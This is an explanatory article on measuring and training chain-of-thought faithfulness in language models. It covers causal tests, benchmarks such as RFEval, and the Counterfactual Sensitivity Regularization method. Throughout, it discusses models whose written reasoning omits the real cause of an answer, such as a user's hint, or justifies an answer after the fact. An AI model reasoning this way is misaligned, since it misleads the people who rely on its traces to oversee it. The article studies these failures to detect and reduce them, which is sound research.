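# Training language models so that their answers depend on their stated reasoning

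## What it means for an answer to depend on the stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Causal consistency regularisation is a family of training methods that try to make the answer depend on that reasoning. Without such training, the answer often depends on the reasoning only partly or not at all. Suppose a model picks C on a multiple-choice physics question. When the user adds "I think it's B", the model writes four sentences about friction and concludes B, without mentioning the user's opinion. Those sentences would mislead anyone reading them to learn why the model chose B.

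The written reasoning is usually called a chain of thought, or trace for short, and the user's remark is called a cue. Models differ a good deal in how often their traces mention cues. *Lie to Me* (2026) used a keyword search to find acknowledged cues in the traces of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The rate was 99.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and 59.5% for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of the group. Keyword matching is a lenient test, since a trace can contain the right word and still give another reason for the answer. Acknowledgment is less common in the text that users see. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate was 93.0% in traces and 0.0% in final answers.

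Developers care whether answers depend on the stated reasoning because people read reasoning traces to oversee models, and the traces are of little help if the model produced its answer another way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model's traces were harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's skill at answering questions about causes ("would the patient have recovered without the drug?") is separate from whether its answers depend on its stated reasoning, though the two topics share vocabulary. For example, *Better Think Thrice* introduces double counterfactual consistency, which checks whether a model can carry out an intervention and predict a counterfactual outcome. A model could pass this check without its answers depending on its stated reasoning.

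### Faithful, correct, convincing

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a trace as faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition taken from Jacovi and Goldberg. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from correctness and persuasiveness, which people easily confuse with it.

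Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24, which is 408. It writes 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 58, adds them and answers 398. If the answer came from those steps, the trace is faithful despite the error. A second model writes the same steps, including the error, but answers 408, so its answer cannot have come from the trace. A third model recognises the product from its training data, then writes a flawless derivation of 408. Its trace is correct and convincing but unfaithful, and no reader could tell this from the text. Grading traces by how good they look is therefore risky as a training signal. The survey warns that reward models (models that score other models' outputs) can favour plausible explanations over faithful ones.

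In 2023, experiments began to support doubts about traces. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added biasing cues to questions and found that the models produced unfaithful reasoning. Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same and altered the trace, cutting it short or inserting a mistake, to see whether the answer changed. The trace changed a 175-billion-parameter model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could already answer the science questions without a trace, which may be why its answers depended so little on it. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning than smaller ones.

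### The causal picture and its two faults

Write q for the question, t for the trace and a for the answer. A language model produces text from left to right, so it draws a trace given the question and then an answer given both:

p(t, a | q) = p(t | q) p(a | q, t)

This factorization holds for any such model, faithful or not. The problem is that the last factor conditions on q as well as t. The question can therefore affect the answer through the trace (q → t → a) and also directly (q → a), and the direct effect does not appear in the trace.

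Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, define a faithful process as one with no direct route:

p(a | q, t) = p(a | t)

Under the strict condition, the question can affect the answer only through the trace. This may be stricter than is desirable as a training target. Many different traces can support the same answer, and Wang and colleagues warn that forcing the trace alone to determine the answer from the start can produce degenerate traces, such as ones that just state the answer. The question also helps the model interpret what it has written. For example, "so the second option fails" is meaningless without the list of options. In practice, methods push a model towards this condition without fully enforcing it.

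The answer may not depend on the trace, in which case a stays the same when t is changed and q is held fixed. The answer may also depend on q in a way that bypasses the trace. Then a changes even with t held fixed, when something about q that should no longer matter is changed. A model can have either of these faults, or both.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested separately whether the answer depends on the reasoning trace and whether it depends directly on the instruction. For the first test, they replaced the numbers in the trace with random digits or, in logic problems, negated the last third of its assertions. For the second, they kept the trace fixed and either paraphrased the instruction or inserted a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is ...". They inferred a causal link when the change in accuracy was significant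 at p < 0.01.

GPT-3.5 had both faults on addition. Its accuracy with its own traces was 0.782. Scrambling the digits in the trace only lowered accuracy to 0.764, while suggesting a wrong answer and leaving the trace unchanged lowered it to 0.228. The same model behaved almost ideally on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Scrambling the traces cut accuracy from 0.742 to 0.018, and suggesting a wrong answer left it almost unchanged at 0.746. Bao and colleagues sorted all 24 pairings of four models and six tasks into four causal structures.

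| Structure | Damaged trace moves the answer | Changed instruction moves the answer, trace held fixed | Pairs (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | yes | no | 4 |
| Common cause | no | yes | 5 |
| Full connection | yes | yes | 10 |
| Isolation | no | no | 5 |

The causal chain is the only desirable structure, and neither of the two Llama 2 models showed it on any task. The categories are also less precise than their names suggest. A paraphrase or a bad hint leaves the facts of the question intact, so an answer that stays the same under both could still come directly from those facts. This is clearest in "isolation", where Bao and colleagues note that the question may simply determine the answer, bypassing the stated reasoning. A causal-chain label therefore does not prove that the strict condition holds.

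A trace can strongly influence the answer and still omit something else that influenced it. When GPT-3.5 did multiplication problems, scrambling its traces reduced its accuracy to zero, so the answers depended on the traces. But when the researchers supplied a perfect worked solution as the trace, a wrong suggestion in the question still cut accuracy from 0.642 to 0.488.

A subtler problem can occur even when the strict condition holds. In the physics example, the user's remark may have biased the four sentences of the trace towards B, and the answer then followed from them. In that case p(a | q, t) = p(a | t) and both faults are absent, but the trace still omits the reason it led to B. Training a model to disclose such cues is a different task from making its answers depend on its traces.

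### The training terms

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss or raise a reward. A handful of terms recur in every method for doing this.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in worked examples. When the examples include reasoning traces, the loss for a question q, trace t and answer a is −log p(t | q) − log p(a | q, t), so the model learns to imitate both the reasoning and the answer.

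Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. It does not require a separate reward model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to one question and each response gets a reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If three of eight responses are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.375, so the three correct responses become more likely and the other five less likely. Training adjusts the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning trace, whether or not the trace affected the answer.

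KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and R it is

KL(P ‖ R) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / R(x)]

KL divergence, D(P‖R), measures how much a probability distribution P differs from another distribution R. It is zero when the two are equal and has no upper limit, since it grows as R approaches zero on an outcome that is likely under P. If P splits 90/10 between two answers and R splits 50/50, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and R gives about 0.51, so their order matters. KL divergence can compare a model's whole distribution of answers before and after an intervention, so it can detect a shift too small to change the most likely answer.

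A regulariser is a term added to the main objective to penalise some unwanted property:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe consistency training in this general form and stress that the task loss has to stay, because consistency alone has trivial solutions, such as always answering B regardless of cues.

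They also point out that SFT and reinforcement learning, as usually practised, score each response by itself, which bears directly on the two faults. The physics answer looks fine on its own, and the problem shows only in comparison with the response to the same question without the remark.

### Why correct answers are not enough

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models commonly uses an outcome reward: 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if not, with no attention to the trace. The chance that the model gives answer a, over all the traces it might write, is

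p(a | q) = Σ p(t | q) p(a | q, t), summed over t

and the expected outcome reward is just this probability evaluated at the correct answer. The sum hides how the model got there. A model that recognises the answer from the question and then writes padding can have the same p(a | q) as one that works the answer out line by line, and so earn the same reward. Nothing in the objective separates them, whether the answer ignores the trace, bypasses it, or does both.

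Outcome rewards may still help when a model cannot reach the answer without intermediate steps, because rewarding the answer then indirectly rewards the steps that help produce it. The evidence is split on how large this effect is.

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO with an outcome reward on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, and repeated the causal analysis. The number of tasks with the ideal causal chain rose from 1 to 4 out of 6, which is encouraging, but the underlying effects changed less dramatically. They expressed each effect as a share of the largest possible accuracy loss. The average effect of a scrambled trace fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%, so answers did not come to depend more on traces. The gain came from a drop in the average effect of a wrong suggestion, from 7.5% to 5.5%. On competition maths this effect fell from 13.1% to zero,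 a real improvement. On LogiQA, a logic test, it fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%, but the task's label changed because the effect was no longer statistically significant. On addition it rose from 7.2% to 20.4%. The labels are also not very stable between studies, since GPT-4's changed on two of six tasks between the group's first paper and this one.

Against this stands RFEval, a benchmark of 7,186 problems in seven areas, from code and mathematics to law. For each problem Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed passage of reasoning that leads to a particular wrong answer. They placed this passage at the start of the model's own trace and let the model carry on from there. An output counts as faithful if it meets two requirements:

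- With and without the planted passage, the trace and the answer take the same position, or the text openly justifies any change.
- The planted passage changes the position of the model's subsequent reasoning or of its answer.

The score includes only cases in which the passage contradicts the model's original position, and coverage is the share of such cases. Of the outputs from twelve open models, 49.7% failed. After controlling for model and task, accuracy had no clear correlation with faithfulness (0.09, 95% interval −0.14 to 0.31).

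Han and colleagues then compared publicly available versions of the same model that differ in their post-training, for two families of 7-billion-parameter models.

| Post-training | Faithful: MiMo-7B | Faithful: Olmo-3-7B | Coverage: MiMo-7B | Coverage: Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.33% | 65.87% | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| SFT only | 60.05% | 61.38% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74% | no data | 0.54 | no data |
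| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.32% | 50.93% | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The most reliable comparison is between the SFT-only row and the last row, because their coverage is nearly equal. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the score by 13.7 points in one family and 10.5 in the other. The remaining rows are harder to interpret. Olmo's score fell from base to SFT, but coverage rose from 0.42 to 0.70, so the two scores are based on rather different sets of problems. MiMo with reinforcement learning alone scored about the same as its base model, which suggests that the combination of SFT and reinforcement learning causes the drop, but this is one result with low coverage. It is also uncertain whether SFT alone is harmless, since Bao and colleagues found on Mistral-7B that SFT weakened the effect of the trace and strengthened that of the instruction.

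Han and colleagues blame the reward, which is based on format and final correctness. To check this, they applied the reasoning-step reward from Open-R1, a public reproduction of DeepSeek's R1 training, to outputs from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Outputs whose trace and answer disagreed averaged 0.671, while coherent ones averaged 0.628.

Their definition may penalize models that are good at catching errors. Under a literal reading, a model fails the second requirement if it spots the planted mistake, says so, and returns to its original answer, because it has changed neither its position nor its answer. This probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because the main cause across the twelve models was incoherence after the planted passage.

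The two results are compatible, since they measure different things on different small models. Both fit the survey's summary of earlier work, in which faithfulness improves at first under outcome rewards, then levels off well short of complete. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that outcome rewards alone are insufficient. A model can learn both to ignore a user's bad hint and to carry an error through its reasoning without correcting it, then print the right answer. Both behaviors raise the outcome reward, but the second leaves a trace that contradicts the answer.

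## How the dependence is measured

In most tests, a researcher records the model's answer, alters the reasoning trace, the question or the model itself, and checks whether the answer changes. Depending on what is altered, the same model can appear to rely heavily on its trace in one reasonable test and hardly at all in another.

### Damaging the trace

Early answering measures how much of the trace a model needs before it reaches its final answer. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 traces per question, cut each one after every sentence, starting from an empty trace, and had the model answer from what remained. The question stayed fixed. If a is the answer after the full trace of n steps and aₖ the answer after the first k, then

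early answering = 1 − area under the curve of [aₖ = a], for k = 0 to n

The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ, and the length of the trace is scaled to 1. A high score means the model needed most of the trace to reach its answer. A score near zero means it gave the same answer from the start. On this area-over-the-curve measure, scores ranged from 0.44 on algebra word problems to 0.02 on the easier school science questions. The scores did not match how useful the traces were. LogiQA had the second-highest score, 0.26, although writing a trace raised accuracy there by only about one point.

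The filler-token test replaces the whole trace with dots and leaves the question unchanged. Lanham and colleagues scored it by accuracy, to test whether the extra computing time that a trace provides explains its benefit. Accuracy did not rise with the number of dots, so time alone did not explain the benefit. Wang and colleagues instead count the share of answers that change when dots replace the trace. A high share suggests that the answers depended on the words, but it could also mean that a long row of dots, which models rarely see in training, disrupted the model's processing.

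A second model rewrites one sentence of the trace to include a mistake. In the original version, the tested model then writes the rest of the trace and answers. One algebra problem required calculating 24% of 30%. When 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, did not find it among the options, and chose 4.67%, which was also wrong. The score is again an area over the curve, and a high score means that errors usually carried through to the answer. A low score is ambiguous because the model may have ignored the trace or may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Counterfactual Outcome Sensitivity, a training objective, penalises answers that stay the same after this kind of change.

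When the researcher instead paraphrases the trace without altering its meaning, the answer should stay the same. If it changes, the model might be using information hidden in the original wording.

A finer score than a count of changed answers uses the log-probability of the recorded answer a:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, t) − log p(a | q, t with step i replaced)

If replacing a step halves the probability of the answer, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The difficulty is that the later steps still fit the old step and may now contradict the new one, so part of the drop may come from confusion. *LIFT* (2025), which trains models using interventions on steps, avoids this in one of its evaluations by deleting step i and everything after it:

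sᵢ = log p(a | q, t) − log p(a | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

This version measures how much step i and all later steps together contribute to the answer. A low score means the earlier steps, or the question alone, had already determined the answer.

### Swapping the trace or the question

The tests so far measure only the link from trace to answer. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) also measures the direct route from question to answer. It uses mediation analysis, a statistical technique that separates the direct effect of one thing on another from its effect through an intermediate.

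One of their questions was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The trace explains that one rules the sea and the other fire. GPT-4 wrote a changed question, which replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and the trace for that question explains that both are sea gods. For the indirect effect, the model gets the Vulcan question with the Neptune trace. For the direct effect, it gets the Neptune question with the Vulcan trace. With q′ and t′ for the changed question and its trace, the scores are

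indirect effect = average of accuracy(q, t) − accuracy(q, t′)

direct effect = average of accuracy(q, t) − accuracy(q′, t)

A high indirect effect means that changing the trace can change the answer, and a high direct effect means that changing the question changes the answer even when the trace is held fixed. On GSM8K, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0. GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21.0 and a direct effect of 30.0, so the more capable model relied less on its trace.

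The names need some care. Paul and colleagues call an effect "natural" when the model writes its own traces and "controlled" when GPT-4 supplies them, as it did for models under 20 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues also report a controlled indirect effect (CIE) and a controlled direct effect (CDE), but they start from the model's own trace and count the share of answers that change:

CIE = share of questions where the answer to (q, t′) differs from the answer to (q, t)

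CDE = share of questions where the answer to (q′, t) differs from the answer to (q, t)

Measures that count changed answers can give different results from measures based on accuracy, because a switch from one wrong answer to another counts as a change but does not affect accuracy.

CDE is the harder of the two to interpret. A careful reader who is asked about Neptune but given an argument about Vulcan would notice the mismatch and might disregard the argument. A model that does the same violates the strict condition p(a | q, t) = p(a | t), but in ordinary use this would be sensible behaviour.

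CIE has a looser end too, because it gives credit for any change. If the new trace leads to D and the model moves from B to C, the score goes up although the model did not follow the trace. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) closes this gap for tasks where the model writes a structured intermediate result from which a program can compute the implied answer. Calling that implied answer C(t), the stricter score is

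strong faithfulness = share of questions where C(t) = a and C(t′) = a′

where a′ is the model's answer after the intervention. The answer must match the trace both before and after the change. Free-form reasoning rarely allows this, since no program can compute what four sentences about friction imply.

### How two tests can disagree

Suppose pens come in packs of three and a pack costs £2. A model has to work out the cost of twelve pens and writes three steps: twelve pens make four packs, each pack costs £2, and four times £2 is £8. The counterfactual trace has six packs instead of four and ends at £12. The probabilities below are invented.

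| What the model reads | Probability of £8 | Probability of £12 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.85 | 0.05 | £8 |
| Question and step 1 | 0.90 | 0.04 | £8 |
| Question and steps 1–2 | 0.94 | 0.03 | £8 |
| Question and full trace | 0.99 | 0.01 | £8 |
| Question and counterfactual trace | 0.05 | 0.93 | £12 |

The model answers £8 wherever the trace is cut, so early answering gives 0, the lowest possible score. Swapping the trace changes the answer, so CIE gives 1, the highest, for this question. Log-probabilities show the same difference. Deleting the whole trace lowers the answer's log-probability by log 0.99 − log 0.85 = 0.15, while replacing the trace lowers it by log 0.99 − log 0.05 = 2.99.

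Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things. Early answering measures whether the model needs the trace to reach its answer, and CIE measures whether changing the trace can change the answer when the question stays the same. The model can get £8 from either the question or the trace alone. When the researcher deletes the trace, the model still gets £8 from the question. When the researcher substitutes a false trace, the model follows it instead of the question. In the original run, the question and the trace both led to £8, so neither test can determine which one the model used.

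Real models show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, before any extra training, scored 0.029 on early answering and 0.962 on CIE on the easier science questions. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts, the scores were much closer, at 0.324 and 0.612. The model got 92.2% of the science questions right but only 60.8% of the StrategyQA ones, so it was probably less able to settle on a StrategyQA answer from the question alone. Training against one of these tests may therefore not improve the other.

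### Making the model unlearn a step

If a researcher cuts the sentence "penguins cannot fly" from a reasoning trace, the fact is still stored in the model's parameters and may still affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the model's parameters and left the question as it was.

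They split each trace into sentences and treated the sentences one at a time. For each, they trained a copy of the model to make that sentence less likely, adding a KL penalty to keep the copy's other outputs close to the original's. The training targeted only content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and altered only the layers where earlier research had located stored facts. The altered copy then answered the question with no trace at all. If pᵢ is the copy that has unlearned step i, and aᵢ is its answer, the two scores are

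hard score = 1 if aᵢ ≠ a for at least one step i, otherwise 0

soft score of step i = p(a | q) − pᵢ(a | q)

The hard score labels a whole trace as faithful or not. The soft score ranks its steps by how much probability the answer loses.

Between 22% and 71% of traces passed the hard test across four models of up to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Unlearning changed more answers than added mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The largest exception was Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where unlearning changed 22% of answers and added mistakes changed 50%. Unlearning was also weakest there, lowering the probability of the targeted sentence by only 19%, which may explain the low score.

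Tutek and colleagues regard the hard score as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a model may have a second line of reasoning that survives, or the training may fail to erase the step. But chance can also raise the score. Their controls show that unlearning one step also changed up to about 5% of answers to other questions from the same dataset. A trace has about five steps, and it counts toward the score if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. For Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, where 4.3% of the control answers changed, five independent tries would produce at least one change in about 20% of cases, compared with a reported score of 31%. This estimate is rough because changes are unlikely to be independent and some control questions draw on the fact that the model unlearned. Chance matters much less for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 71% on the same questions.

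The method applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace, a limit that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also notes. This excludes every case in which writing the trace changed the answer, and those are the cases where the answer most clearly depended on the trace. The test also measures a different property from the earlier ones. A high score means that the trace describes knowledge the model uses when it answers directly, but not that the model based its answer on the written text. A training method could therefore make answers depend more on the trace without raising this score.

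*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a related test that does not change the model's parameters. The test identifies concepts that are active inside the model both when it answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning, then subtracts them from the model's internal activity while it answers directly. If the answer becomes much less probable, that is evidence that the shared concepts help produce it.

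### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability measures how much a trace helps an outside reader, usually a second model called a simulator, to predict the first model's answers. Nobody damages the trace or alters the model. The score is

simulatability = simulator's accuracy given q and t − its accuracy given q alone

Paul and colleagues used this basic method with fine-tuned T5-large models as simulators. The simulator predicts the answer to the same question, which is often too easy. A trace that ends "so it must be C" reveals the answer whether or not the earlier reasoning affected that answer.

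A stronger form of the test changes the question and checks whether the trace still predicts the model's answer. Suppose a model reasons that a whale is not a fish because it breathes air. A reader would then expect the model to say that a dolphin is not a fish either. If the model calls the dolphin a fish, the trace was a poor guide to how it decides. A high score on changed questions means that the trace conveys something general about the model's behaviour, but it does not establish that the trace caused the answer, because a model could reach its answers without using the trace and still describe accurately what it does.

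### Checks on the tests

Checking whether a test can recognise faithful explanations requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created these by editing what models believe. For example, one version of a model believes that Rihanna is a researcher, and another believes that she is a lawyer. Both answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which guessing would do half the time.

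The experiment tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on four tasks. The table leaves out the analogy task, where the paper's own check suggested that the edits had mostly failed.

| Share of pairs ranked correctly (Qwen / Gemma) | Fact checking | Object counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
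| Added mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

No test beat guessing by a statistically significant margin in all eight pairings of model and task. Paraphrasing came closest, with significant results in five, though its margins were small. The filler-token test did very well with Qwen on fact checking but much worse than guessing with Gemma on the same questions. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that damaged text is unusual input for a model and that models differ in how they react to it.

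These figures come from versions of the tests that measure how far the answer's probability moves. Versions that only record whether the answer changed did far worse. On Qwen's fact checking, for example, the filler tokens test's score fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Such low scores don't mean these versions are nearly always wrong, because the formula counts a tie as a failure and a yes-or-no test will usually give both explanations the same score. Simulatability, another yes-or-no test, scored below 0.08 everywhere, probably for the same reason. Yes-or-no scores lose less information when they are averaged over hundreds of questions, as in most evaluations of training methods.

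Wang and colleagues chose filler tokens and early answering as their main tests, citing the conference version of Zaman and Srivastava's study as evidence that these are among the most reliable. The figures above, from the preprint, do not support that choice. But those figures come from short, mostly ready-made explanations, and a test that fails on one sentence could still work on a trace of several hundred words.

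Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared tests with human judgments instead. They used FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of traces from four models that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. One of the benchmark's scores removes each step in turn and averages the shift in the answer's probability:

step-removal score = (1/n) Σ |p(a | q, t) − p(a | q, t without step i)|, summed over i

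A test's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random unfaithful trace below a random faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.349, so it tended to rank the unfaithful traces as more faithful than the faithful ones. Simply marking every wrong answer as unfaithful got 0.696, because 69% of the unfaithful traces led to wrong answers.

They then separated right answers from wrong ones. Among right answers, the step-removal score did even worse, at 0.333. It averaged 0.230 on traces that people considered faithful and 0.405 on traces they considered after-the-fact justifications. A plausible explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, as in the pen example, so its answer hardly changes. Among wrong answers, none of the automatic scores did detectably better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to read and judge the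 traces, did better in both groups, with 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

Human labels are an imperfect standard because people cannot see how a model reached its answer. In Tutek and colleagues' study, ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with how much unlearning that step lowered the answer's probability. Angdembay and colleagues partly address this problem by using labels from an experiment instead of annotators. They found the same reversal on traces where a hint had changed the model's answer but the trace did not mention the hint.

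Where in the trace the researcher intervenes also affects the result. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, cut off everything after it, and measured the model's margin, the gap between its raw score for the correct answer and its best score for a wrong one. After adjusting for differences between models, they computed

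loss of margin = 100 × (margin with clean trace − margin with corrupted trace) / |margin with clean trace|

If corrupting the reasoning trace lowers the measure of the model's confidence in the correct answer from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A negative score means that the corrupted trace made the model more confident in the correct answer. Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 on a logic task, despite 99% accuracy.

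Ye and colleagues report that the effect of a corrupted step peaks 70–85% of the way through the trace and then fades, but their table shows a less consistent pattern. On maths problems, the effect peaked at step 5 or 6 of 8 (63–75% of the way through) in all three models. On the logic task, it peaked at the last step in two of the three models, and so never faded. The results come from 100 examples per task and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

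Even where the effect fades, the late steps may still be faithful, because the earlier steps may have already settled the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the trace cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model ignores the step. In a maths problem, for example, the last sentence may only repeat a total that the model has just worked out. A training penalty that required every step to have equal influence would penalise that sentence.

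## Penalising an answer that survives a broken trace

A developer can turn the added-mistakes test into a training method by breaking a step of the trace and penalising the model if its answer stays the same. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) call this Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR) in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*. They revised the paper in January 2026 and renamed it *Causal Consistency Regularization*. The new abstract describes the same method and repeats the main claims. The algorithm, proofs and tables that follow come from the September 2025 text.

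CSR suits reasoning in which a single symbol can make a step valid or invalid, as in arithmetic, formal logic and code. Most of the experiments used Llama-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters.

### One training step

Akter and colleagues illustrate the method with a GSM8K problem. Jessie starts with 20 dollars and pays for four packs of crayons at 2 dollars a pack, and the model has to work out what remains. A training step on this problem would go as follows:

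1. The model writes a trace t: 4 × 2 = 8, so 20 − 8 = 12.
2. Given the question and the trace, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, p(a | q, t). The task loss is −log p(a\* | q, t), where a\* is the correct answer, 12.
3. A small second model, the editor, swaps one or more operators to make a counterfactual trace t′. Here it changes 20 − 8 to 20 + 8.
4. A verifier checks both traces. Unless t is valid and t′ is invalid, the program stops here and trains on the task loss alone.
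5. The model reads the same question with t′ and assigns new probabilities, p(a | q, t′).
6. The program subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the two distributions from the task loss, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the result.

In one line:

total loss = −log p(a\* | q, t) − λ × KL(p(a | q, t) ‖ p(a | q, t′))

Because of the minus sign, the loss is lower when the broken trace moves the answer. The main experiments all use λ = 0.5.

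The KL term trains the step from trace to answer, and nothing in the loss directly rewards writing a better trace. The task loss can also work against the KL term. Suppose the model's trace t contains a mistake and leads to 10, when the correct answer is 12. The verifier rejects t, so the KL term drops out, but the task loss still raises the probability of 12. Training here teaches the model to give the correct answer in spite of its trace. The paper estimates that 8–12% of training examples began with an incoherent trace.

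### The editor and the verifier

The editor is a tiny transformer with six layers. It learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat edits that earned a high reward:

editor's reward = KL(p(a | q, t) ‖ p(a | q, t′)) − c × length of the edit

The constant c discourages long edits. What counts as an edit, and how the verifier checks it, depends on the task.

| Dataset | Trace | Example of an edit | Verifier |
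|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Worked arithmetic | + becomes − | Rule-based check |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents) | Supporting sentences | Replace the entity that links two documents | Model that judges whether one text follows from another |
| ProofWriter (logic) | Rules applied in order | Reverse a rule's conclusion | Program that checks whether the conclusion follows |
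| MBPP (short Python problems) | Plan and code | < becomes <= | Unit tests, at least one of which must fail |

The editor earns a higher reward for edits that already change the model's answer. This is a strange choice, because the model most needs to learn from broken traces that leave its answer unchanged. In practice, 72% of the editor's edits change an operator in the final step, compared with 30% of random edits. Akter and colleagues count this as a strength because such edits have more impact. But a model could handle many of them correctly by relying mostly on the last line of the trace.

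The reward does seem to matter for the results, though. Removing its KL part lowered the paper's faithfulness score by 12.2 points on average.

### What it means to answer 12

That score is Counterfactual Outcome Sensitivity (COS). CSR is the training objective, and COS measures how well it worked:

COS = share of correctly answered questions where the answer to (q, t′) differs from the answer to (q, t)

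Like CIE, COS gives credit for any change of answer, but it leaves out questions that the model got wrong to begin with.

In the crayons example, a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning answers 12 when given either trace. After CSR, the model answers 12 when given the original trace and 28 when given the altered one. Akter and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model ignored its last step, while the CSR model depends on its trace.

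The example doesn't support that conclusion. The editor changed only the sign, so the altered line reads "20 + 8 = 12 dollars left". A model will answer 12 if it copies the result stated in the trace, works out the answer from the question alone, or corrects the false equation, which CSR also penalises. The CSR model answered 28, which appears nowhere in the trace. It used the altered sign but did not use the stated result. That is one way to depend on a trace, but it is not clearly better than copying the trace's conclusion.

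An edit to an earlier step makes the problem worse. If the editor changes 4 × 2 = 8 to 4 ÷ 2 = 8, the next line still subtracts 8 and ends at 12. To reach 18, the answer the new sign implies, the model would have to recalculate both lines internally and ignore both written results.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a cleaner way to build altered traces. It concerns process reward models, which score reasoning one step at a time. Each corrupted trace contains one invalid step, and every later step is consistent with the error. For the crayons, the altered trace would read 20 + 8 = 28, so Jessie has 28 dollars left. A model that follows this trace answers 28 whether it copies or calculates, so the test no longer counts copying from the trace as ignoring it. An answer of 12 is still ambiguous, because the model may have used the question or corrected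 the mistake.

### A term with no ceiling

Suppose that 12 and 28 are the only possible answers, and that the model gives 12 a probability of 0.95 after the original trace. If the altered trace reduces this to 0.05, the KL term is

0.95 × log(0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.95) = 2.65

The table compares this case with a smaller and a larger shift. It also shows two other measures of distance between distributions that Akter and colleagues tried in place of KL divergence.

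| Probability of 12 after the altered trace | Most likely answer | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 28 | 2.65 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 6.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The answer has already changed by the second row, and the third row would score no better on COS, yet the KL term more than doubles. With λ = 0.5, that lowers the total loss by a further 1.86, enough to offset a drop from about 0.95 to 0.15 in the probability of the correct answer to another question. Training can therefore reduce the loss by pushing an answer that has already changed still further, at the expense of accuracy on other questions. The paper mentions smoothing for probabilities close to zero, which keeps the KL term finite, but its limit then depends on an arbitrary constant.

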